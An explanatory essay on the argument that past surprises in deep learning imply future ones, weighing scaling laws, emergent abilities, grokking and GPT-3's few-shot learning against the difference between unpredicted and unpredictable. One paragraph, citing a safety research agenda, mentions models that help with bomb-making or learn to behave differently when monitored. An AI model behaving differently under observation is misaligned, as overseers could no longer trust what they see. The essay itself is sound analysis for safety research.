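# Past surprises in deep learning as evidence that larger models will surprise: unpredictable, or only unpredicted?

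## What is the argument from past surprises?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which large neural networks learn from examples. Several times, a network has grown larger or trained for longer and then done something few people expected. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 researchers described small networks that failed on unseen puzzles for a long time and then abruptly solved nearly all of them. In the argument from past surprises, some researchers infer from such episodes that still larger models will also behave in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps dangerously. The strength of the argument depends on whether people could have predicted these changes.

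### Networks, loss and scaling laws

A neural network turns an input, represented as a list of numbers, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters or weights, and adds up the results. The parameters start out random. A training program then runs the network on examples (the training data), measures the error in each output (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Because a network can memorise its training data, researchers hold back some data as test data. The loss on the test data measures how well the network handles examples it wasn't trained on.

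A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10 per cent, and a loss of 1.6 means about 20 per cent.

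Scale has three ingredients: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied all three. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that test loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. For models with plenty of data they fitted this formula:

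L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that depends on how researchers split text into tokens. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. From 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, the predicted loss drops from about 2.3 to about 1.6. No one could infer from that drop that the larger model can add three-digit numbers.

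The original coefficients are now out of date. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a similar law with different ones in 2022, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that both the form and the coefficients may change with the network's design and the range of sizes. Textbook treatments such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also add a floor below which loss cannot fall, and treat the law as a local empirical model that is not guaranteed to hold outside the range where it was fitted. There is now some theory behind the curves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent from two measurable properties of text, and the result agreed well with experiments on two small datasets.

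### Why a logarithmic axis can make change look sudden

Because model sizes span many orders of magnitude, researchers usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the size by ten. If the loss axis is logarithmic too, a power law like the one above becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. Plots of test scores also have a logarithmic horizontal axis, but their vertical axis is usually an ordinary percentage.

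Suppose that a model's accuracy on some task grew in exact proportion to its parameters:

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.08% |
| 1 billion | 0.8% |
| 10 billion | 8% |
| 100 billion | 80% |

These points lie on a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis the first three sit along the bottom and the last is far above them, so the model appears to have crossed a threshold. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) complains that readers have to look closely to notice which kind of axis such a graph uses.

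Jason Wei co-wrote the 2022 paper that defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he replots one of that paper's graphs on a linear axis and the spike is still there, so the logarithmic axis cannot account for every case. A logarithmic axis is also a fair choice for people who build models, because developers tend to multiply scale from one generation to the next. In the table, a laboratory that goes from 10 to 100 billion parameters sees accuracy leap from 8 to 80 per cent in one step, though it would have seen the leap coming if it had trained a 40-billion-parameter model on the way.

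### Steinhardt's argument

*Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a blog post of 11 January 2022 by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an unusually explicit statement of the argument from past surprises. Its central idea comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Steinhardt defines emergence as any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and a phase transition as emergence that happens sharply, though other writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A nuclear reaction is a phase transition because it starts sharply once enough uranium is packed densely together. Emergence can also be gradual, as when a growing population allows more of its members to stop farming and take up other work.

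Laid out as premises, with one that he takes for granted, the argument runs like this:

1. Increases in quantity often bring changes in quality, in physics, biology and economics as well as in computing.
2. Machine learning has already gone through at least four such shifts, and the gaps between them are shrinking.
3. Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending measured trends, and a trend line does not show behaviour of a kind that has yet to appear.
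4. Developers will go on scaling up their systems (the unstated premise).
5. Therefore people should expect larger systems to behave in new ways that no present trend indicates, including failures that today's systems do not show, and should start thinking about those failures now.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Steinhardt dates the first shift to around 1995 and attributes it to storage. Researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, and statistical translation was proposed in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The delay was largely due to hardware. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and the IBM model needed a corpus of 2.87 million sentences. Steinhardt attributes the second shift, around 2015, to computation. Faster hardware let researchers train very deep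 networks, which do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce and far better when they are plentiful. In machine translation, one general method replaced years of hand-built engineering.

The other two shifts are closer to what people now mean by a surprise. In 2020 GPT-3 showed strong few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Steinhardt points to its score on BLEU, the standard scale for translation, which rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained the model specifically to translate from examples. Grokking followed in 2021. Networks that learned small mathematical datasets had perfect accuracy on their training examples after 1,000 steps but almost none on unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen examples started to rise only after about 100,000 steps and was close to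 perfect by a million. Steinhardt lists several other candidates, including chess concepts that the game-playing system AlphaZero acquired at around 32,000 training steps, but regards them as less clear-cut.

He calls all four surprises phase transitions, but the first hardly fits his own definition, since the price of storage fell over many years. This matters less to his conclusion than to the third premise. A slow change can still surprise a forecaster who is watching some other quantity, but it leaves early traces that a trend-follower could pick up, while a sharp change may leave none.

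Steinhardt uses the four dates to argue that predicting the future purely by extrapolating trends is self-defeating. Trends broke around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021, so someone who believes in extending trends should expect them to break more and more often. Four points are weak evidence of a trend, and he concedes in a footnote that selection and recency bias have probably affected the list. He still expects that a carefully chosen list would support his claim, and offers to bet on more phase transitions with any reader who will take the other side.

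Steinhardt does not want to discard trends either, since he writes that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. He advises combining extrapolation, which he calls the engineering worldview, with a more philosophical approach that reasons from thought experiments and general considerations. A reader objected that all the evidence for past transitions came from the engineers, and that the post gave no case in which the philosophers had predicted better. Steinhardt answered that he thinks neither approach is inferior. He put the field's default at about 95 per cent empirical work to 5 per cent philosophy and said he would like something closer to even, with his own leaning at 70 to 30. The reader still had a point, because evidence that trend lines miss things does not show that another method would predict them, and much of the argument's practical value depends on whether any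 method can.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

If loss follows a smooth law, jumps in ability are puzzling. The central claim of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is that a large model's overall loss is highly predictable from the resources that go into it, but its specific abilities are not. The paper came from the AI company Anthropic, and several of the researchers, including Kaplan and McCandlish, had also written the 2020 scaling-law paper.

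Ganguli and colleagues explain that a model's overall loss can be easier to predict than its performance on a particular task because loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task makes up a tiny share of that text. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, a model that suddenly learned to add would do much better on those tokens, but its average loss would barely change. They compare this with weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages because single data points vary far more than the average of many.

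The comparison shows how smooth loss and abrupt abilities can coexist, but not that any given ability is impossible to forecast. The paper itself says it is not clear when or why the jumps occur. Michaud, Liu and colleagues later proposed, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), that a network's skills come in discrete chunks, which it learns in order of how often the training text requires them. If those frequencies follow a power law, many small jumps add up to a smooth power law in the loss. The team found tentative support for this in language models. If they are right, when an ability appears would depend on how often the training text requires it, which forecasters could in principle measure beforehand.

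Ganguli and colleagues give three examples as evidence of jumps. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion model got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the 280-billion model scored 60 per cent. In a family of Google models, the share of the models' programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

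A logarithmic axis for model size can make proportional growth look like a sudden jump. In the Google case, the model's success rate doubled when its size doubled. In the addition case, a thirteenfold increase in size between the last two models brought a tenfold increase in accuracy, so only the earlier rise, from under 1 per cent to 8, looks steeper than a straight line. The Gopher models are too far apart in size to show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual. All three results would still surprise a developer who trains one model at each power of ten and looks only at the scores, but they are weaker evidence for thresholds than the graphs suggest.

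The same paper describes another kind of surprise, which has less to do with size. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. Players of the game AI Dungeon, whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. The researchers also had language models predict from a short description whether a defendant would reoffend, a task the models were not built for and one the researchers consider inappropriate for such systems. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

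### Others who use the argument

AI safety researchers were already arguing from past surprises a few months before the 2022 posts and papers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that Steinhardt co-wrote, cites grokking and GPT-3's arithmetic, which the model acquired without explicit arithmetic training. It also cites an ability discovered late, when users of an image-and-text model found after its release that the phrase "generated by Unreal Engine" markedly improved its pictures. It then turns to hazards, such as models that give seamless help with bomb-making or learn to behave differently when someone is monitoring them. The precedents are harmless, so the step from them to these hazards rests on analogy. The paper recommends that large research groups scan their models for many abilities that nobody has yet observed, starting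 with the harmful ones.

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, makes the two halves of Ganguli's thesis the first two of his eight points. His strong example of predictability is OpenAI's forecast of a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance, made from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of the final model's resources. For unpredictability, he describes BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks on which scores may rise gradually, rise abruptly, stay flat, fall or fluctuate as models grow. He therefore says that a laboratory paying for a bigger model is "buying a mystery box". He also notes that people seem to have discovered GPT-3's few-shot ability only after training it, and its ability to reason step by step only months after its public release.

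By 2026 a version of the claim had reached governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and warns that this makes planning difficult. Its example is again addition. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in how people used the models, not from scale alone. Bengio and colleagues are also more cautious than Bowman was three years earlier. They write that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make them easier to forecast.

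## What is the difference between unpredicted and unpredictable?

A researcher who writes that nobody saw an ability coming could mean that nobody tried to forecast it, that a few people did forecast it but their colleagues took no notice, or that no forecast could have succeeded. Developers of larger models can fix the first two problems by trying harder to forecast abilities and by paying attention to the forecasts others make. But if no forecast could succeed, they can find out what a model does only by building it.

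### Four verdicts on a past change

The mildest verdict is that some people foresaw the change and the field ignored them. Supporting it requires a forecast written down before the change and specific enough to have been wrong. A remark that bigger networks will do amazing things fits nearly any outcome. There must also be some evidence that people who could have acted on the forecast knew of it and carried on as before. One correct forecast is weak evidence, because when many people guess, somebody is usually right. It counts for more if the forecaster gave reasons and the change came about for those reasons.

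A change is unpredicted if nobody, or almost nobody, forecast it. The evidence for this is a search that finds no forecast in the places where one would have appeared, such as papers, forecasting questions and research plans. Expressions of surprise are weaker evidence. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, writes that the unexpected abilities of these models surprised even their developers and that "no one previously imagined" such a result. He cites the GPT-3 paper for the developers' surprise, but he cites no search of earlier forecasts for the broader claim.

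Showing that a change was unpredictable at a given date takes more than showing that nobody predicted it, since a whole field can neglect an easy measurement. An investigator must show that the models, data and methods available before the change would have given a forecast no better than a guess. The conclusion applies only to that date. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that some abilities may be predictable further ahead with different measures of progress, but leaves open how far ahead.

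The strongest claim is that a change was unpredictable in principle, meaning that no method could have forecast it with less compute than the training itself. This is very hard to establish because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. One successful forecast from small models that take little compute to train would refute it. Proving it would require showing that no shortcut exists, and a long record of failed attempts would only be suggestive.

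Anyone judging whether a past surprise was unpredictable or only unpredicted already knows how things turned out. *Hindsight Bias*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes the bias as people's belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiments in 1975. In a related study that Bernstein et al. (2016) recount, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to rate the likely outcomes of President Nixon's coming trip to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely recalled having thought it likely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, lists one success and two failures. Whether or not the effect is reliable, a dated document is better evidence of what people expected than their memory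 is.

### What a forecast can be about

A forecaster might predict that something new will appear, which ability it will be, at what scale or training step it will appear, or what consequences it will have. Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting the others right.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on equal amounts of text in twenty languages. In every earlier run, the model became fluent in one new language every thousand steps, in an order that changed with the random seed. The laboratory can forecast that the next model will be fluent in one language by step 1,000 and in all twenty by step 20,000. But it has no better than a one-in-twenty chance of naming the first language, and Welsh could come anywhere in the order. If none of the laboratory's safety testers can read the first language, the run will have a consequence nobody planned for.

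People who write about surprises often mean only one of these. Bowman says it is largely impossible to predict when models will start to show specific skills, which concerns the ability and the scale. Steinhardt offers to bet on more phase transitions, so he is confident that something new will appear, but he does not forecast what it will be. The argument from past surprises also predicts that more will come, so it fails if surprises are unpredictable in every respect.

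Nolfi separates the question of which abilities a model of a given size will learn from the question of which abilities such models could ever learn, and he thinks the second has an answer. Human minds shaped human language, so a model that learns to predict human text should need only abilities that people have, and should not develop others. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and had no such limit. His answer is a hypothesis, and by his own contrast it becomes weaker when developers add trial-and-error learning to text prediction. He also grants that it does not rule out superhuman performance or undesirable behaviour.

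Consequences are the hardest of the four to forecast because they depend on what people do with a model after training. Broad forecasts may still be possible. Ganguli and colleagues note that harmful properties such as toxicity can grow alongside useful ones, so a developer could expect more toxic output from a larger model without knowing who will encounter it or where.

### Where unpredictability in principle could come from

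Many systems can be predicted without simulating every step. An astronomer, for example, can work out where a planet will be in a century without tracing its orbit day by day. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. Even a forecaster who knows the rules and exact starting state of an irreducible system has to do this much computation. In a chaotic system, by contrast, forecasts fail because the forecaster lacks complete information about the starting conditions.

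Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, conjectures that most complex-looking systems are irreducible. On Wolfram Science, the book's website, he says he strongly suspects this. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* he also connects the core phenomena of machine learning with irreducibility. The idea is plausible for training, since each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. But people who want to forecast a model usually want to know what it will be able to do, such as whether it can add, and they rarely need its exact parameters.

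In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much a forecaster gains by predicting in less detail. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update at every step by a fixed rule that depends on the cell and its two neighbours. For each of the 256 such rules, they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced every block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that the simplified row would follow. They succeeded with 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the simplified row follows rule 128, which soon reaches a steady state.

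Rule 110 is the crucial case because, to the physicists' knowledge, it was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible. It also simplifies to a predictable rule, but the prediction is only that one particular five-cell pattern never appears after the start, which tells a forecaster almost nothing. The physicists could construct a better example by running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side and ignoring the half that follows rule 110. The experiments establish that an irreducible system can be predictable in outline, but not that the outline will contain anything a forecaster wants to know.

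We can sometimes predict a system's overall behavior without being able to predict its details. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 molecules in the air of an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the pressure in the room is easy to predict. Similarly, a scaling law forecasts a language model's loss without forecasting any of its parameters. We need experiments to find out whether a model's abilities are also predictable in outline.

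Chance is another possible source of unpredictability. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. If an ability appears under some random seeds and not others, a forecaster can give only a probability before the seed is chosen. Once the seed is fixed, the uncertainty is again about the result of a computation, since repeating exactly the same arithmetic produces the same network. The probability itself may be easy to measure, as with the one-in-twenty chance in the invented example.

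### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers draw a similar line between two kinds of emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the low-level parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, arguing that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts.

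Chalmers lists neural networks among the examples whose high-level behaviour can be derived from the low level, though perhaps with great difficulty. A network's output follows by arithmetic from its input and parameters, and the parameters follow from the training program, the data and the seed. If addition in GPT-3 were strongly emergent, someone could repeat the whole calculation from these and still be unable to derive the model's answers. Claims of emergence in neural networks are therefore claims of weak emergence.

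There is more than one kind of weak emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. He counts chance events among the external conditions. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps and then settles into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the simulation.

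Chalmers's version of emergence corresponds to "unpredicted", because it depends on what observers expect, and he calls emergence a psychological property. Bedau's version depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, so it is close to "unpredictable in principle". A writer who confuses the two mistakes a fact about researchers for a fact about networks. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, though, some philosophers object that Bedau's version also describes only the limits of our knowledge.

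Much about Bedau's weakly emergent systems can still be predicted. You usually have to run a particular random grid to learn whether it will soon produce a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid. But anyone who runs many random grids can measure how often gliders appear and state the frequency as a law. Researchers found scaling laws in much the same way. Bedau also cites a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every possible grid, whether it will ever settle down. That proof doesn't apply to training, because a training run ends after a finite number of steps. To show that forecasting the result of training takes as much computation as the training itself, someone would need a different proof.

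### Why surprise is not enough for emergence

Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition of an emergent ability that such abilities cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This rules out one method of prediction but leaves open whether others could work. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) ask what "cannot be predicted" means here. They also object to how the word "emergence" is used, arguing that neither a sharp gain nor an observer's surprise makes an ability emergent.

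What they require is a new and shorter description of the system, one that leaves out the details of the parts and still predicts what the system does. Fluid dynamics is their model case. It describes water by bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without the position of any molecule, and it needs no sudden change. For a language model, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a small number of internal variables that explain the ability without reference to individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

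1. Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
3. The system compresses information and works with the compressed version.
4. It finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. Abilities that it gained on one task help it with different ones.

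Krakauer and colleagues set a high standard for calling a language model's abilities emergent because of where the model's structure comes from. A crystal's large-scale properties come from interactions among simple, nearly identical atoms, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training fits its parameters to an enormous body of structured human text. When it does something impressive, the structure may already have been in the text, and "trained" may be a better word than "emergent". A sudden gain in ability isn't enough to show emergence, because a computer program can also fail until a programmer adds the last missing piece and then work at once, and nobody would call that emergence.

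Krakauer and colleagues find three kinds of emergence claim about language models: sharp gains with scale, abilities that nobody trained the model for, and internal models of the world. The first two depend on the assumptions that the ability is new, general and not memorised, that simpler models lack it, and that it was unexpected given the training data and the model's size. They judge that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. They find the third kind the most provocative. In an experiment that did not involve scaling, researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. But the evidence that the network used this representation to choose its moves was weak, and another study described it as a large "bag of heuristics".

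Their argument is mostly about what should count as emergence, so it gives a developer limited reassurance. An ability that fails all five conditions can still surprise people and do harm. But the argument does undermine the inference from "emergent" to "unpredictable", because an emergent property in their sense makes a system easier to predict. However, scientists usually find the shorter description by studying a system that already exists, and a forecaster would need it before then.

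### The verdicts set against the four things predicted

One change can receive a different verdict in each column of this table. The cells give the evidence that would justify each verdict.

| Verdict | That something new will appear | Which ability | At what scale or step | With what consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by some and ignored | A dated forecast of new behaviour from growth | A dated forecast that names the ability | A dated forecast with a size or step | A dated warning that names the use or harm |
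| Unpredicted | A thorough search turns up no such forecast | A search turns up only other abilities | A search turns up no size or step, or only badly wrong ones | A search turns up no such warning |
| Unpredictable with the tools of the time | Earlier models gave no sign of a coming change | Earlier models and data did not single out the ability | Earlier measurements fitted many different thresholds | No test then available could have exposed the use or harm |
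| Unpredictable in principle | No shortcut could reveal a coming change | The ability varies with the seed, or no shortcut could identify it | No method could find the point more cheaply than the run itself | The outcome depends on later human choices that even the finished run does not reveal |

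## Did anyone foresee that language models would learn from examples in the prompt?

Steinhardt and Bowman both count GPT-3's few-shot learning among the surprises. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular job, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. They trained it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its parameters. With few-shot prompting, the model learns from a few examples in the prompt, and its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

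### What OpenAI measured

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from web pages, then tested the models on several dozen tasks under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the one-shot condition, it also contained one worked example. In the few-shot condition, it contained as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens a model could process at once, usually between 10 and 100.

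One of the simplest tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word, so that "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" becomes "reciprocal". Each extra example in the prompt helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. Averaged over 42 tasks, few-shot scores also rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did, though the team warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Individual tasks varied a great deal, as these percentages of correct answers show:

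| Task | Prompt | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | Zero-shot | 1.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| | Few-shot | 5.5 | 19.6 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Zero-shot | 42.7 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| | Few-shot | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | Zero-shot | 33.7 | 54.7 | 70.9 | 78.9 |
| | Few-shot | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |

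On WebQuestions, the examples added 4 points for the smallest model and 27 for the largest. On HellaSwag, they added nothing at any size. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the gain from examples grew to 16 points at 13 billion parameters, then shrank to 7 at 175 billion because the zero-shot score rose faster than the score with examples.

LAMBADA is the most instructive of these tasks. The missing word is always the last in its sentence, but a language model isn't told this, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. A few fill-in-the-blank examples show that exactly one word should follow. These examples lowered the smallest model's score by 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. With examples, the model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78 per cent, beating the previous record of 68 per cent, which Microsoft's Turing-NLG had set with 17 billion parameters.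 Tracking progress only by model size would have missed this gain, because it came from a change in the prompt.

GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49 per cent, while guessing scores 50. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 72 with 32 examples per task. Google's older BERT-Large scored 69 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

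### The jump in translation

Steinhardt's evidence for a sharp change is translation, where he has GPT-3's BLEU score rising from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one by a human. It starts from four fractions, p1 to p4, which are the shares of the machine's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the human version:

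BLEU = 100 × b × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The factor b lowers the score of translations that are too short and otherwise equals 1. If b is 1, shares of 60, 40, 25 and 15 per cent give a score of about 31. A system with half as many correct words and very few correct sequences, say 30, 6, 1 and 0.2 per cent, scores about 2.4. BLEU can therefore make a weak translator look almost unable to translate.

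The GPT-3 series has two models in Steinhardt's range, with 125 and 350 million parameters. These are the few-shot scores for two of the six language pairs that OpenAI tested:

| Parameters | Romanian to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 350 million | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| 760 million | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 29.2 | 17.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 34.8 | 23.0 |
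| 13 billion | 37.0 | 26.6 |
| 175 billion | 39.5 | 29.7 |

Steinhardt's twenty-point rise is about right for Romanian to English, but the rise for English to German was nine points. A logarithmic axis doesn't explain the first jump, because a score that grew in proportion to model size would have gone from 1.3 to only 3.5. After that, the scores in both columns rise gradually, and Brown and colleagues describe the overall trend as smooth. Their account is compatible with Steinhardt's because the jump occurs at the very bottom of the size range.

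The jump also appeared in models much smaller than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 scored only about 5 when translating from English to French and 11.5 from French to English. OpenAI had filtered foreign-language pages out of GPT-2's training text, leaving about 10 megabytes of French. In GPT-3's training text, 7 per cent of the words were in languages other than English. Steinhardt grants that the training text can change the model size at which an ability appears. Anyone who knew that OpenAI was adding foreign text could have expected smaller models to translate better, but they could not have predicted a particular score.

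### Who had seen part of it

The idea that a network with fixed parameters can learn from its input is much older than GPT-3. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Each sequence came from a different mathematical function, and at every step the network received a new input along with the correct answer to the previous one. After training, with its parameters frozen, the network could still work out a new function from the examples in the sequence. But they had trained it specifically to do this, and their work did not imply that a model trained to predict ordinary text would learn to do this too.

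In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, and found that a single unit inside it had learned to track whether a review was favourable. OpenAI said at the time that this surprised its researchers. To use this "sentiment neuron", though, the researchers still had to train a small classifier on labelled reviews.

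A year later OpenAI published GPT-1, with 117 million parameters. Its developers mostly fine-tuned it, but they also tested it without fine-tuning on several tasks at intervals during training. They used hand-written rules to turn its text predictions into answers. To classify a film review, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Scores rose steadily during training. A reader could have predicted from these curves that more training would further improve performance without fine-tuning, but the curves compared training steps rather than model sizes, and the prompts contained no examples.

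Also in 2018, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce published the Natural Language Decathlon, or decaNLP. They rewrote ten tasks, including translation and summarising, as questions about a passage, and trained one network on all ten. A user could choose the task with an ordinary sentence. This was an early version of the prompt's form, but not of learning a new task from the prompt, because the network had seen labelled data for each task.

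OpenAI came closest in its 2019 paper on GPT-2, which showed that zero-shot scores rose with model size. Two of the tests were actually few-shot, because the prompts included pairs of English and French sentences for translation and sample questions with answers for factual questions. The results were poor, with GPT-2 answering 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly. Still, the method and an upward trend with size were both published more than a year before GPT-3. The 2021 review *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* treats the three GPT models as one line of work in which the number of parameters seems to have been the key to better zero-shot performance.

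OpenAI drew the same inference. Brown and colleagues note that loss falls smoothly with scale and reason that in-context learning might show similarly strong gains. They say they trained the 175-billion-parameter model to test this hypothesis. That conflicts with Bowman's remark that people seem to have discovered the few-shot ability only after training GPT-3. The paper also reports the results, so it is not a forecast published in advance. But the GPT-2 experiments show that OpenAI was already prompting with examples, and it probably would not have paid for a model more than a hundred times larger without expecting it to do better at this.

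Outside OpenAI, expectations were lower. Bisk and colleagues (2020), in a paper that Brown and colleagues cite, noted that one record-holder on LAMBADA was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 1.5 points higher. They concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record by 8 points zero-shot and by 18 few-shot. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes GPT-3's performance with few or no examples as "surprising behavior" that was "mostly absent" from GPT-2.

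People also disagreed about whether the GPT-3 results were surprising. In an online forum debate about the paper, the pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner Nostalgebraist argued that the results only confirmed that existing trends continued up to 175 billion parameters, and that he would have expected few-shot scores to grow with size because GPT-2's zero-shot scores had. Another commenter accused him of hindsight, arguing that nobody could have predicted what the curves for particular tasks would look like. The commenter also listed eight tasks on which performance seemed to stay flat and then leap. Nostalgebraist replied that the leaps were indistinguishable from noise.

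Both have a point about the leaps. One of the eight tasks, CB, has only 56 test questions, so the rise from 66 to 82 per cent at the last step amounts to nine more correct answers. BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, and the few-shot scores for the four largest models were 70.3, 70.0, 70.2 and 77.5 per cent. That last rise is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. As for the commenter's main charge, Nostalgebraist made his prediction only after the results were out. He got the direction of the trend right, but the commenter had asked about its shape.

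### How an induction head works

Knowing what inside a network produces in-context learning helps in judging whether anyone could have predicted the shape. The best-understood part is the induction head, a type of attention head. Transformers contain many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head scores every earlier token by how well it matches what the head has learned to pick out, then adds information from the high-scoring tokens to the current position.

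An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Suppose a story introduces a character named Zeb Okoro, and many sentences later the text reaches "Zeb" again:

1. An attention head in an early layer has copied into every position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "Okoro" therefore holds two pieces of information, that the token here is "Okoro" and that the one before it was "Zeb".
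2. At the second "Zeb", a head in a later layer gives a high score to any earlier position marked as coming after "Zeb", and so picks out "Okoro". Researchers call this step prefix matching.
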